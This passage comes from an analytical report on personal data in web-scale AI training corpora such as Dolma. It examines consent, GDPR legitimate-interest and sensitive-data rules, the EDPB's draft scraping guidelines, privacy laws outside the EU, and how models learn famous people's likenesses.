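If hackers post a hospital's records on an open website, anyone can read them, but few people would say that this makes the records free to use. Even supporters of free use therefore need a condition beyond public access, such as that whoever published the information had the right to do so. Crawlers do not check this.

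The Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, show how such material can affect outsiders. Brown and colleagues found a message in which an employee shared the social security number of his wife, who did not work for the company, to arrange insurance. But some leaks serve the public. More than 300 journalists worked in secret for over a year on the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies, before publishing their findings. A rule against all leaked material would exclude this reporting, but allowing everything might expose the journalists' sources.

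**Information that several people share.** Pruitt's forum post also reveals her brother's heart condition. Brown and colleagues argue that individuals mostly cannot give informed consent to training. One reason is that even experts only partly understand what models retain and disclose. Another is that everyone who shares a piece of information would have to agree to its use. Suppose that 80% of people would agree, independently of each other. If a page contains information about five people, the chance that all of them agree is

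0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A curator would lose two thirds of such pages even though most people had no objection. The brother could also stop Pruitt from contributing her own account of her illness. Individual consent works badly for information about illness, divorce and debt because these usually involve more than one person.

These cases show problems with both simple rules. Allowing all publicly available text would include stolen medical records that someone posted online, while requiring consent from everyone a text is about would exclude most journalism and many people's accounts of their own lives. A reasonable standard has to depend on who published the text, whom it is about and what could happen to them, none of which affects how Dolma filters email addresses and phone numbers.

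### What people say they expect

If a use of information is judged by the setting in which people shared it, their expectations matter. According to Solove and Hartzog, earlier research consistently shows that people want control over their personal data and that their expectations depend on the situation.

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI). Participants answered on a five-point scale whether AI companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent".

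| Answer | Public | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 90% | 64% |
| In favour | 4% | 31% |
| Average, where 5 is most in favour | 1.39 | 2.21 |

Most people in both groups therefore rejected the idea that companies may train on whatever is public. The result is less informative about privacy in particular. Loakman and Lin discuss it mainly as a question about the consent of copyright holders, but their wording mentioned neither copyright nor personal information and did not specify whose consent it meant. One participant may have been thinking of an illustrator who loses work to an image generator, and another of their own family photographs. The question also covered only companies, so it does not show what people think of a nonprofit that publishes a corpus for research. It did not cover whether safeguards or a right to removal would change their minds.

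The exact percentages are also unreliable because the participants were not a random sample. Loakman and Lin recruited them through university mailing lists, social media and a site where people exchange survey answers. Most lived in Europe, and all answered in 2025. In random samples of the same size, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for the public and 11 for practitioners, so chance alone would not explain the gap between the two groups. But these margins do not account for the possibility that people with strong views about AI were more likely to take part.

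Loakman and Lin cite Dolma as an example of "highly curated and ethically collected data", in contrast to collections that pay little attention to licences and copyright. Most of the participants in their study wanted companies to get consent, but Ai2 did not get it from the people in Dolma. A corpus can handle licences and copyright well and still include Pruitt's operation without her agreement.

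### The Bluesky dataset

A dispute in November 2024 showed how strongly some people object to such reuse. An employee of Hugging Face published a dataset of one million posts from Bluesky, a social network, for machine learning research. The posts were public, and he had collected them without bypassing any restriction, through a feed that Bluesky provides for outside developers to build on the network.

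Many users were angry. Some had joined Bluesky partly to avoid platforms that train AI on their posts, and the company had said earlier that month that it did not use posts to train generative AI. That promise covered only Bluesky's own conduct, and the network's open design lets anyone collect its posts. The employee soon removed the dataset and apologised for not respecting the principles of transparency and consent.

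The protest shows that some users did not expect this use, despite the open technical design and explicit public setting. The share of users who objected is unknown, because people who did not mind had little reason to say so. The protest had a limited effect, since other people responded by publishing larger collections of Bluesky posts.

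## What does the law allow without consent?

The Hugging Face employee took the Bluesky posts down because users objected. Whether he also broke the law depends on which jurisdiction's law applies. European Union data protection law covers personal data even when it is on a public web page. California, Singapore and several other places exempt some or all publicly available personal data.

### Why consent is rarely the legal ground in Europe

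The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), puts most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller needs one of six legal grounds for each use, such as consent or legitimate interest.

The most detailed account of how these rules apply to scraping is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July 2026. The board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators who write them also enforce the law.

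The EDPB considers consent an unlikely legal ground for scraping because a scraper has no direct relationship with the people on the pages and usually cannot identify them all. It also does not treat posting on an open page as consent to scraping for a specific purpose, even if the site has no robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may fetch.

The draft builds on the board's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, which answered questions from the Irish regulator. The board accepted that legitimate interest can cover training AI models, case by case. It also concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, so the GDPR may apply to a finished model as well as to its corpus. In an interview with Euronews (2024), digital rights advocate Dominguez de Olazabal warned that the opinion gave national regulators broad discretion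 and could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

Suppose a private, nonprofit institute in Dublin had built Dolma. Because the institute is in the EU, the GDPR would protect everyone in the corpus, including Carol Pruitt, wherever they live. To rely on legitimate interest, the institute would have to show that its interest is legitimate, that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and that the interests and rights of the people in the corpus do not override that interest.

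### Is the interest legitimate, and is the data necessary?

An interest counts as legitimate if it is lawful, precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB has accepted developing a conversational assistant and detecting fraud as possible examples. For a general-purpose model whose uses are not yet decided, it recommends stating the objective, including whether it is commercial or scientific and whether it is internal or external to the organisation.

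The Dublin institute could state its interest precisely for its own models. It wants to study how training data shapes a language model, and it publishes the data so that others can check its work. Stating an interest for everyone else who downloads the corpus would be harder, because a licence like Dolma's allows them to use it for almost anything, and it is hard to be precise about an interest that covers every user's purposes.

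Necessity also has two parts. The use must serve the stated purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it equally well. The EDPB suggests narrower collection criteria, pseudonymised data, or synthetic data generated by a program.

Ai2 has to justify the personal data in the corpus, not just the amount of text. Its own tests make that harder for contact details, because models scored the same whether Ai2 masked the details or dropped the pages containing them. Keeping those pages therefore had no measurable benefit. A curator could answer that this is true of almost any small part of a corpus, and that necessity can only be judged for the collection as a whole.

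The EDPB states that data minimisation, the duty to process no more personal data than the purpose requires, does not prohibit training on very large amounts of data. But it expects the controller to work out before scraping begins which personal data the model does not need.

### Weighing the two sides

In the balancing test, the EDPB gives more weight to people's interests if the data is sensitive or concerns children, or if the scraping is indiscriminate. It also counts people's loss of control over their information and a "chilling effect", in which people may censor themselves if they believe someone is collecting whatever they write. The consequences are more serious because data is difficult to delete from a trained model.

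If the balance goes against the controller, safeguards can still shift it. The EDPB lists several, including:

- leaving out pages that could expose people to abuse or physical harm
- leaving out data behind a login
- letting people object before the collection starts
- publishing an updated list of the scraped sites
- limiting memorization, for example by deduplication

It also suggests leaving out personal data that people may not realise is public, such as names and addresses in a searchable online directory. The lists of phone owners and voters that auditors found in C4 might fit this description.

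Only safeguards beyond what the law already requires are supposed to count in the balance. The draft is not entirely clear about which safeguards qualify, because it describes leaving out certain kinds of data both as a duty under data minimisation and as a safeguard.

A company that collects voice recordings for a voice generator and takes no measures against misuse cannot rely on legitimate interest, but a developer of a text model generally can if it meets the conditions in the left column below. The right column applies these conditions to a corpus like Dolma.

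| Condition in the EDPB's example | A corpus like Dolma |
|---|---|
| All sources are freely accessible | Mostly met, since large crawls rarely get past a login |
| The people concerned clearly made the content public themselves | Not met for the fire story or for Dana's blog post about her aunt |
| No copyright-protected text whose owners have objected to text and data mining | Uncertain, because a curator cannot easily find every objection |
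| Measures against memorization | Partly met through deduplication; the rest is up to whoever trains the model |
| Technical or contractual limits on harmful output | Not met, since the licence imposes none |
| Help for people who want to exercise their rights | Partly met through a removal form |
| A public privacy policy that names the sources | The web address of each page is public, though in the data rather than in a policy |

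A corpus that misses some of these conditions may still pass the test, but its curator would have to show this without relying on the example. The condition about self-published content is the hardest for any general web corpus to meet, because news stories, obituaries and family blogs are mostly about people other than the writer.

### Reasonable expectations and robots.txt

The EDPB says a controller should consider what people could reasonably expect to happen to their data. It acknowledges that many people now know that others may collect and reuse what they post. But it denies that they can expect this in all situations, for all purposes and for every kind of data.

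As a rule of thumb, people are more likely to expect reuse of what they made public themselves. The kind of site also matters, as does the person's position, for example whether they are a child or a public figure. Pruitt could more easily foresee that strangers would read her post in the open patients' forum than that the newspaper would publish a sentence about her operation.

A site's settings can change the outcome of the balancing test. The EDPB considers that users can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape their content if the platform is open, does not ban scraping and tells users that others may scrape it. In the EDPB's view, users cannot reasonably expect this if the platform blocks scrapers through robots.txt and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out programs) and states that it does not allow AI training on their data. The law firm Reed Smith concludes in *EDPB web scraping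 guidelines for AI* that a scraper who ignores robots.txt now risks failing the balancing test, in addition to any dispute over copyright or terms of service.

Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* objects to this use of robots.txt. Zyte sells scraping services, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its main point is sound. A site's operator sets the file, not the people who write or appear there. A platform may therefore block crawlers even though some of its users want as many readers as possible, or admit them even though some want none.

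The robots.txt file on Pruitt's forum shows what the operator wants. It can also affect what Pruitt reasonably expects if she knows about it, a condition the EDPB includes when it discusses such blocks. Few patients read a forum's robots.txt, so the file is better evidence of what a scraper should have respected than of what any particular user expected.

### Notice to the people in the corpus

The GDPR normally requires a controller to tell people when it gets their data from another source. Article 14 makes an exception if telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The controller must weigh that effort against the effect on people who are not told, considering how many there are, how old the data is and what safeguards exist. The EDPB warns controllers not to rely on the exception routinely unless they work on archives, research or statistics.

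It illustrates the difference with two cases:

- A developer collects posts from forums and social media going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, about thousands or millions of people. Telling each of them would take disproportionate effort.
- A developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses. It has to tell each one.

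Dolma is similar to the large collection in size and age, but the developer in that case also leaves out pages where people are directly identifiable, whereas Dolma keeps names. The Dublin institute could still argue that it cannot contact everyone who appears in 3.7 billion web documents, and it would probably be right. Its case would be weaker on safeguards, which are part of the same assessment.

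A controller that uses the exception must publish the information instead. The notice must cover the types of data, the purposes, the legal ground and the sources as completely as possible. The EDPB calls it good practice to include a searchable list of the scraped web addresses with their collection dates. An open corpus that stores the address of every page comes close to this, while a company with a private corpus usually publishes much less.

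A public notice helps only people who look for it. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes such notices as "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one".

### What a curator should leave out

Before collecting data, the controller should define what data it wants, map the data, and exclude sites that typically contain sensitive information or that children mainly use. It should also exclude sites whose operators clearly oppose scraping. During and after collection, it should filter out items that software can recognise by their format, such as phone and social security numbers, and replace or pseudonymise personal data where feasible.

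The filter on the first Dolma handles phone numbers as the EDPB recommends. Ai2's description of Dolma 3 mentions no such filter for web pages, so a European curator who copied that recipe would struggle to explain why it dropped an easy and well-known measure. Neither version does much to follow the other half of the EDPB's advice, since Ai2 didn't exclude patient forums or similar sites on the basis of what people write there.

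The advice on planning also assumes that the organisation training the model controls the crawl. Ai2 started with existing snapshots, so it could only choose what to keep.

### Sensitive data swept up by accident

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using special-category data, such as information about Pruitt's heart surgery, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

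On that reading, every general web corpus has a problem, because some of its pages are bound to reveal something sensitive about a named person.

The EDPB looks to *GC and Others* (2019), a case about search engines, for a way to limit the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages with sensitive information about them. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine, but only within the limits of its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a link when the person concerned asks, but does not have to examine the whole web in advance.

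For scraping, the EDPB would allow a similar argument if four conditions hold. The table applies them to the Dublin institute.

| Condition | The Dublin institute |
|---|---|
| The activity has relevant similarities with a search engine | Doubtful: both copy the web, but a corpus does not lead readers back to the page |
| The sensitive data is incidental and left over despite efforts to exclude it | Only if the institute has made such efforts, and a filter for email addresses is not one |
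| It is difficult or impossible to tell whether the data is there | True of a single page in advance, but less so once language models can find many such pages |
| The controller takes measures to prevent the data from spreading | Very hard, because anyone can download the corpus |

To meet the last condition, a controller must filter before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it is found, test the model's resistance to extraction, and monitor and filter its output after release. A company can do all of this if it keeps its corpus private and runs the model on its own servers. The publisher of an open corpus can only filter and delete, because it does not control the models that others train. The draft therefore favours closed development on this point, even though a company's filtering is much harder for outsiders to check than an open publisher's.

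Privacy World doubts that the comparison works for any AI model. The court could be flexible because a search engine can reliably remove a result for the person who asks. Nobody can do the same for a trained model. A corpus falls in between, because the institute could delete the fire story from its own copy and from future downloads, but not from copies people have already downloaded.

At least one court has been more permissive. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Drawing on *GC and Others*, it reasoned that the ban on processing sensitive data covers third parties mentioned in those posts only once they ask for removal. The ruling was interim, and Meta had offered its users a way to object. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether *GC and Others*, which concerned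 a search engine, extends to AI training.

### Data that a person has "manifestly made public"

One exception to Article 9 covers sensitive data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice held that the person must have deliberately chosen, through a clear action, to make the data accessible to the general public.

*Schrems v Meta* (2024) considered how far such a choice extends. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned his sexual orientation in 2019 during a public panel discussion in Vienna that was also available online as a recording. Meta had been showing him advertising that appeared to be aimed at gay people, based on data about his activity on other websites and apps. The court accepted that he might have made his orientation manifestly public, and left this for the Austrian court to decide. Even if he had, the exception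 would cover only what he disclosed, and would not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation that it had obtained elsewhere.

Pruitt's texts show how little of a web corpus this exception covers:

- The newspaper published her operation without hearing from her, so she did not make it public.
- Her niece Dana made the same choice for her in the blog post.
- Pruitt did write the forum post herself, on a page open to everyone. The exception may cover her dizzy spells, although a court might ask whether someone writing under a username to fellow patients meant to address the general public.
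- It does not cover her brother's heart condition, since he posted nothing.

To use the exception, a curator would have to know who wrote each page and whom it is about. The exception lifts only the prohibition in Article 9, so the curator would still have to pass the legitimate-interest test for the same page.

### What the law allows for research

The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research. If someone has lawfully collected data for another purpose, research counts as a compatible further use. Researchers may be excused from notifying each person, and from deleting data if deletion would seriously impair the research. Article 9 also has a research exception, but only where EU or national law provides for it. All of this depends on safeguards, such as pseudonymising the data if the research can still succeed that way.

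The preamble to the GDPR interprets research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. The Dublin institute would have a good claim that its experiments on training data count as research. It is less clear whether building a large language model is itself research. The EDPB adopted separate draft guidelines on scientific research in April 2026. In a comment to the board, Manab (2026) criticises them for not addressing model building, which he considers the most consequential current use of the research rules.

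Publishing the corpus adds another difficulty, because everyone who downloads it would have to find their own legal ground for using it. A linguist who uses it to study spelling is doing research, but a company that uses it to build a sales assistant probably is not. A curator who wanted to rely on the research rules could restrict access to researchers, as the Harvard Facebook team did, but the corpus would then no longer be open.

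### Where Common Crawl and Ai2 fall

The EDPB limits its draft to private entities, so it does not cover a public university that scrapes the web. It also leaves out "data brokers" who scrape data and only hold datasets for others, without intending to train AI models themselves. These organisations still have to follow the GDPR, but the draft does not include guidance for them.

Common Crawl fits the description of such a broker, although brokers usually sell their data and Common Crawl gives its data away. In *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026), it describes its mission as preserving the public web and providing open access to it. The draft covers private organisations that train their own models, such as Ai2. It would treat Ai2's use of Common Crawl's snapshots as the reuse of a ready-made dataset, and Ai2's separate crawl for PDFs as scraping. Ai2's publication of Dolma is harder to classify,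 because Ai2 then holds a dataset for other organisations, as Common Crawl does.

According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a summary by another law firm, a developer that takes over a dataset someone else scraped is a separate controller from the scraper. The scraper is in principle not responsible for what the developer does, and the developer has to justify its own use. This conflicts with the practice of builders who assume that an earlier curator has dealt with the personal data.

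Both organisations are American, and the GDPR covers only some organisations outside the EU. It applies to those that use personal data in the activities of an EU establishment, offer goods or services to people in the EU, or monitor their behaviour. Hengesbaugh, in *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, expects regulators to claim authority over foreign scrapers that target European sites, particularly if they have a subsidiary or other operation in the EU. A nonprofit in Seattle with no European office would have good arguments against such a claim.

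The law is more likely to reach a curator's users. A company in Munich that downloads Dolma becomes the controller of its copy. According to Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping*, the EDPB has made clear that companies that only use a finished model can also face enforcement if they fail to check whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully.

### Too lenient or unworkable?

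EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, asked the EDPB in October 2026 to state more firmly that scraping for AI training is almost never lawful. It also objects to the gap for data brokers. If nobody applies the rules when the original scraper collects the data, later users receive a dataset without anyone having set limits or assessed the risks. Dolma's history supports this objection, since the largest decisions about what to copy were made before Ai2 was involved.

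Privacy World, by contrast, objects that the EDPB expects controllers to set precise criteria and filters before crawling the web, even though it admits that a controller who crawls without fixed criteria may not know which personal data it holds. The firm thinks a company can meet such duties only by documenting that it tried, and that the EDPB should openly call this a standard of diligence.

The firm also argues that output filters should not count in the balancing test, because the data stays in the model and the filter only hides it. This is partly right, since a filter does not give Pruitt back any control over her information. But it does make her employer less likely to learn about her operation, which is one of the consequences the test is meant to weigh.

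It also criticises the EDPB's treatment of copyright. The EDPB makes respect for copyright a condition in its favourable example, which brings disputes between scrapers and website owners into a privacy test. Privacy regulators often lack the contracts and other evidence needed to settle these disputes.

Industry lawyers disagree about whether the draft is workable. Wouter Seinen of Pinsent Masons thinks it leaves some questions open but gives more certainty both to platforms that want to innovate and to those that want to keep their users' content out of AI training.

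The guidelines are not final. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only the first version. Reed Smith does not expect the final text before the end of the year, and it could take much longer. For comparison, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) took just over a year, from a first draft in September 2025 to a final version in September 2026.

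### The Digital Omnibus

The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws. Its Article 88c would state in the GDPR that legitimate interest can cover developing and operating AI. Another provision would add an exception to Article 9 for special-category data in AI systems.

The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed their minds about Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* describes a draft of 15 April 2026 that rejected it. The governments agreed a new position on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that brings the idea back as Article 88bis.

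Under the new text, as summarised in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), controllers could use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, with safeguards and a right to object. Special-category data could be present only as an incidental remainder. A controller that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

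Critics and supporters disagree about how much this would change. noyb's *AI* (2026), from the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls the provision a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically treat the interests of AI companies as overriding. Cornelißen reads it more narrowly, since many companies already rely on legitimate interest and the balancing test would remain as part of that legal ground. If he is right, the article would mainly settle that developing AI is a legitimate interest, which the EDPB already accepts in many cases. If courts took it to mean that the balance should normally favour developers, Pruitt would lose most of her protection. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose country held the Council's presidency, said the agreement maintained "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance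 but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

For open corpora, the rule on sensitive data may matter more than the dispute over Article 88bis. Publishing a corpus passes everything in it to third parties, so a curator who found the sentence about Pruitt's operation would have to remove it. But the duty begins when someone finds the data, so a curator who never searches might avoid it. Unless regulators also required a search, curators would benefit from knowing less about their own corpora.

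None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Only then can the Council and Parliament negotiate a final text with the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the Parliament were still far apart in early October.

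### Six laws outside the EU

Other legal systems rely more on exemptions for public information, but they define such information differently. The table compares six privacy statutes. The last two columns show what each statute would mean for the newspaper's sentence about Pruitt's operation and for her own forum post, if it applied to the curator.

| Law | Rule for public information | The newspaper's story | Her forum post |
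|---|---|---|---|
| California: Consumer Privacy Act | Does not cover government records, information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public, or information passed on by someone to whom the person disclosed it without restricting the audience | Exempt | Exempt |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | Does not cover data that the person made public, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish | Not exempt | Exempt |
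| China: Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Allows use "within a reasonable scope" of information that the person disclosed or that is lawfully public, unless the person refuses; requires consent if the use has a major effect on the person | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits |
| Singapore: Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | Requires no consent for data that is generally available to the public | No consent needed | No consent needed |
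| Canada: Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act | Exempts only listed sources from consent, such as directories, public registers, court records, and publications to which the person provided the information | Consent needed | Consent probably needed |
| Japan: Act on the Protection of Personal Information | Requires consent to acquire sensitive data, unless the person, the press, a public body or certain others made it public | No consent needed to acquire it | No consent needed to acquire it |

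How the Indian and Canadian laws treat information depends on who disclosed it, which matters a great deal for web text. India's exemption removes a blogger's own data from the law altogether, but it does not cover the fire story, because Pruitt did not write it and the newspaper had no legal duty to publish it. Indian law also has no general ground of legitimate interest, so a curator would need her consent or a separate exemption for research. Under rules published in November 2025, most of the Act's duties take effect in May 2027.

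Canada's list dates from 2000 and mentions magazines, books and newspapers. In a 2021 case about the face recognition company Clearview AI, Canadian privacy regulators decided that social media pages are not publications in this sense. They would probably reach the same conclusion about a patients' forum.

The laws also differ on Dana's blog post. In Singapore, a curator needs no consent because anyone can read the post. In California, it is probably exempt too, if Pruitt told her niece about the diagnosis without asking her to keep it to herself. In Japan, a curator would need Pruitt's consent to acquire the diagnosis, since Dana is neither the patient nor a journalist. In 2025, Japan's privacy regulator proposed dropping the consent requirement for public data used only to produce statistics, a category the regulator says can include some AI development.

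An exemption from consent does not remove every duty. Singapore still requires a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. In China, it is unclear what the exception's "reasonable scope" means for a language model, or how the exception relates to the separate consent that Chinese law requires for health information. Japan generally requires consent before an organisation gives others personal data from a searchable database. This could affect the publication of a corpus, though it is debatable whether raw web text is such a database.

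Some of these laws would not apply to Ai2. California's covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size, and Canada's covers mainly commercial activity. A nonprofit can therefore publish a corpus without coming under either law, but a company that trains on that corpus may be subject to them.

### Should public information be exempt?

Hong and colleagues argue from their audit of CommonPool that exemptions for "publicly available" information are too broad. They want lawmakers to reconsider the concept so that it meaningfully limits AI development based on indiscriminate scraping. Much of what they found, such as referees' phone numbers in résumés, was public only in the sense that a crawler could reach it, but an exemption based on access treats it as if someone had chosen to share it with everyone.

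California's wording partly reflects the problem, because a business needs a reasonable basis for believing that the information became public lawfully. But a company that automatically collects billions of pages forms no belief about any individual page. The condition has no effect if a general assumption about the web is enough, and hardly any web corpus meets it if the law requires some check of individual pages.

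In *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000), the law professor Eugene Volokh argued that a right to control what others communicate about you is a right to stop them from speaking. American courts give this argument considerable weight. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court protected a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name it got from a police report. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech. A ban on publishing a collection of public web pages would face a serious challenge under these decisions. Such a ban could also affect historians, search engines and the auditors who downloaded CommonPool.

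The argument is weaker against narrower rules, such as a duty to mask phone numbers or to delete a diagnosis on request. These rules leave the newspaper free to print its story and everyone else free to discuss it. Courts have also accepted limits on what companies do with public material. In 2021 an Illinois judge let a case against Clearview proceed, although the company claimed a free-speech right to make face recognition data from public photographs. The state could require consent for making this data because doing so went beyond looking at the photographs.

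In 2025, an Alberta court combined the two positions in another case about Clearview. It found that the province's list of public sources, which resembles the federal one, was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression, because even ordinary uses such as web search required consent. The court widened the exemption to cover material that people post online without restricting access. But it left in place the separate requirement of a reasonable purpose and the regulator's finding that Clearview did not have one.

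## Are public figures treated differently, and should they be?

The story about Carol Pruitt's kitchen fire also quotes the town's mayor. Most legal systems protect his privacy less than hers because residents need to know how he does his job, but Dolma's filters treat the two the same.

### Who counts as a public figure?

Officials are the clearest case of public figures. Celebrities hold no office, but they have large audiences, and many make a living from the attention. People known mainly in their own field, such as a surgeon who wrote a standard textbook, are harder to classify, as are people like Pruitt, who are in the news once because something happened to them.

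American law draws the line mainly in defamation cases, which are about false statements. Since the 1960s, public officials and public figures have had to prove "actual malice" to win damages, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* (1974) set limits on who has to meet this test. Elmer Gertz was a lawyer for the family of a young man whom a Chicago policeman had killed. A magazine falsely accused Gertz of taking part in a Communist campaign against the police. He had served on city committees and attended the inquest, but the Supreme Court held that he was a private person. It described three kinds of public figure:

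- people with general fame and "pervasive involvement in ordering the affairs of society", who are public figures for all purposes
- people who step forward to influence a particular controversy, who are public figures only for that controversy
- people who become public figures without seeking attention, which the court thought must be "exceedingly rare"

The court gave two main reasons for the stricter rule. Public figures can usually answer a false story through the media, and most have accepted the risk of attention. Neither reason applies to Pruitt, who was in hospital when the story appeared. Two decisions from 1979 also suggest that she and the surgeon would be private people. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest*, the court treated a man as private even though his conviction for contempt had made the news in 1958. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*, it did the same for a scientist whose publicly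 funded research a senator had mocked, partly because critics can't turn someone into a public figure by attacking them.

These cases cover only false statements. When a statement is true, American courts mainly ask whether it is of public concern, and they give publishers a lot of leeway. In 1940 William Sidis, a former child prodigy who had spent years avoiding attention, lost a privacy case against *The New Yorker* over a profile of his adult life. Being a private person would therefore help Pruitt if someone falsely said she had an illness, but might not help her much if they repeated true information about her real one.

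European courts rely less on sorting people into groups. In *Von Hannover v Germany* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered magazine photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco shopping, riding and on holiday. German courts had held that someone so famous must tolerate most pictures of her in public places. The European court disagreed because she held no official post and the photographs added nothing to a debate of general interest.

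In *Axel Springer v Germany* (2012), the same court sided with a newspaper that had named a television actor after police arrested him for cocaine possession at the Munich beer festival. The judgment lists what courts should consider, including:

- whether the report contributes to a debate of general interest
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- how the person has dealt with the press before
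- how the publisher got the information, and whether it is true
- what the report contains, and how it affects the person

The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar balance to search engines in *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González had found that searching his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale of his property, over debts he had settled long before. The court held that people can ask a search engine to stop listing a page under their name, known as delisting, if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. A delisted page stays online, and people can still find it with other search terms. A request can fail if the person's role in public life gives the public a stronger interest in finding the page.

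According to guidance that EU regulators adopted later that year, politicians, senior officials, business people and members of regulated professions usually have such a role. So the surgeon, who would probably be a private figure in an American defamation case, has a public role in Europe, but mainly in matters about her work.

### Famous people appear more often

Ai2 did not apply any of these tests when it built Dolma. Even the PDF filter for Dolma 3 is based on document type, not on whether the people in the document are well known. Fame still makes a difference, because more is written about famous people.

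Hong and colleagues searched their sample of CommonPool for names from Pantheon 2020, a list of about 48,000 people who were alive when it was compiled and had Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. They report finding 45,829 of these names in about 113,000 images or captions, which scales up to an estimated 113 million across all of CommonPool. Donald Trump's name appeared more than twice as often as any other.

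The number of different names looks high, at about two and a half items per name. Because fame is so uneven, a sample of this size would probably miss many of the less famous people. Captions that list several people may partly explain the high number. The search also matched names rather than people, so it would count a private person who shares a celebrity's name as the celebrity.

Even so, celebrities make up a small part of the people in CommonPool. Presidio flagged names in the text of 3.3 million images in the same sample. Even if half of these flags were wrong, the 113,000 celebrity items would equal only about 7% of the images with a real name. Some of the other names would belong to dead or less famous public figures, but it would be hard to argue that a web corpus is mostly about people who chose a public life.

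Models also learn famous people better, as expected from the experiments on repetition. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for text-to-image models. The study covered 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, from world-famous to obscure, and used page views as a measure of fame. Four models then produced four pictures of each person, and face recognition software compared these with a real photograph.

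The more famous the person, the closer the likeness tended to be. The correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Fame accounts for only about 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness.

In a second test, they gave each person a slightly altered name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. If a model has learned a face, its pictures for that name should look like each other and unlike its pictures for other names. A simple classifier used these two signs to tell the real names from the altered ones. The table shows how often it would rank a random real name above a random altered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

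| Model | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL Base | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous tenth, the scores were between 0.41 and 0.56, so the models handled real names much like invented ones. When a model hasn't learned a name, it generates a plausible face based on the gender, race and age it associates with that name. It would probably do the same for Pruitt, since even the most obscure people in the test have a Wikipedia entry.

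Fame is still a poor predictor of whether a particular model can reproduce someone's likeness. The two Stable Diffusion models produced a recognisable likeness of the actress Casey Wilson, but the Flux models did not. Some users suspect that Flux's developer removed names from the captions before training, which would protect famous and private people alike.

*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested three commercial language models on 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed over the previous year. The models recognised between 93% and 99% of them.

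This knowledge can affect private people who share a famous name. Wang and Song gave the models short texts about an ordinary person, for example someone who had joined a community choir, and asked for the person's occupation, age and country. The texts included none of these, so the right answer was that they were unknown. One model gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used an invented one. The other two almost never made this mistake. A one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a name with someone famous eliminated the error.

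### How companies draw the line in a model's answers

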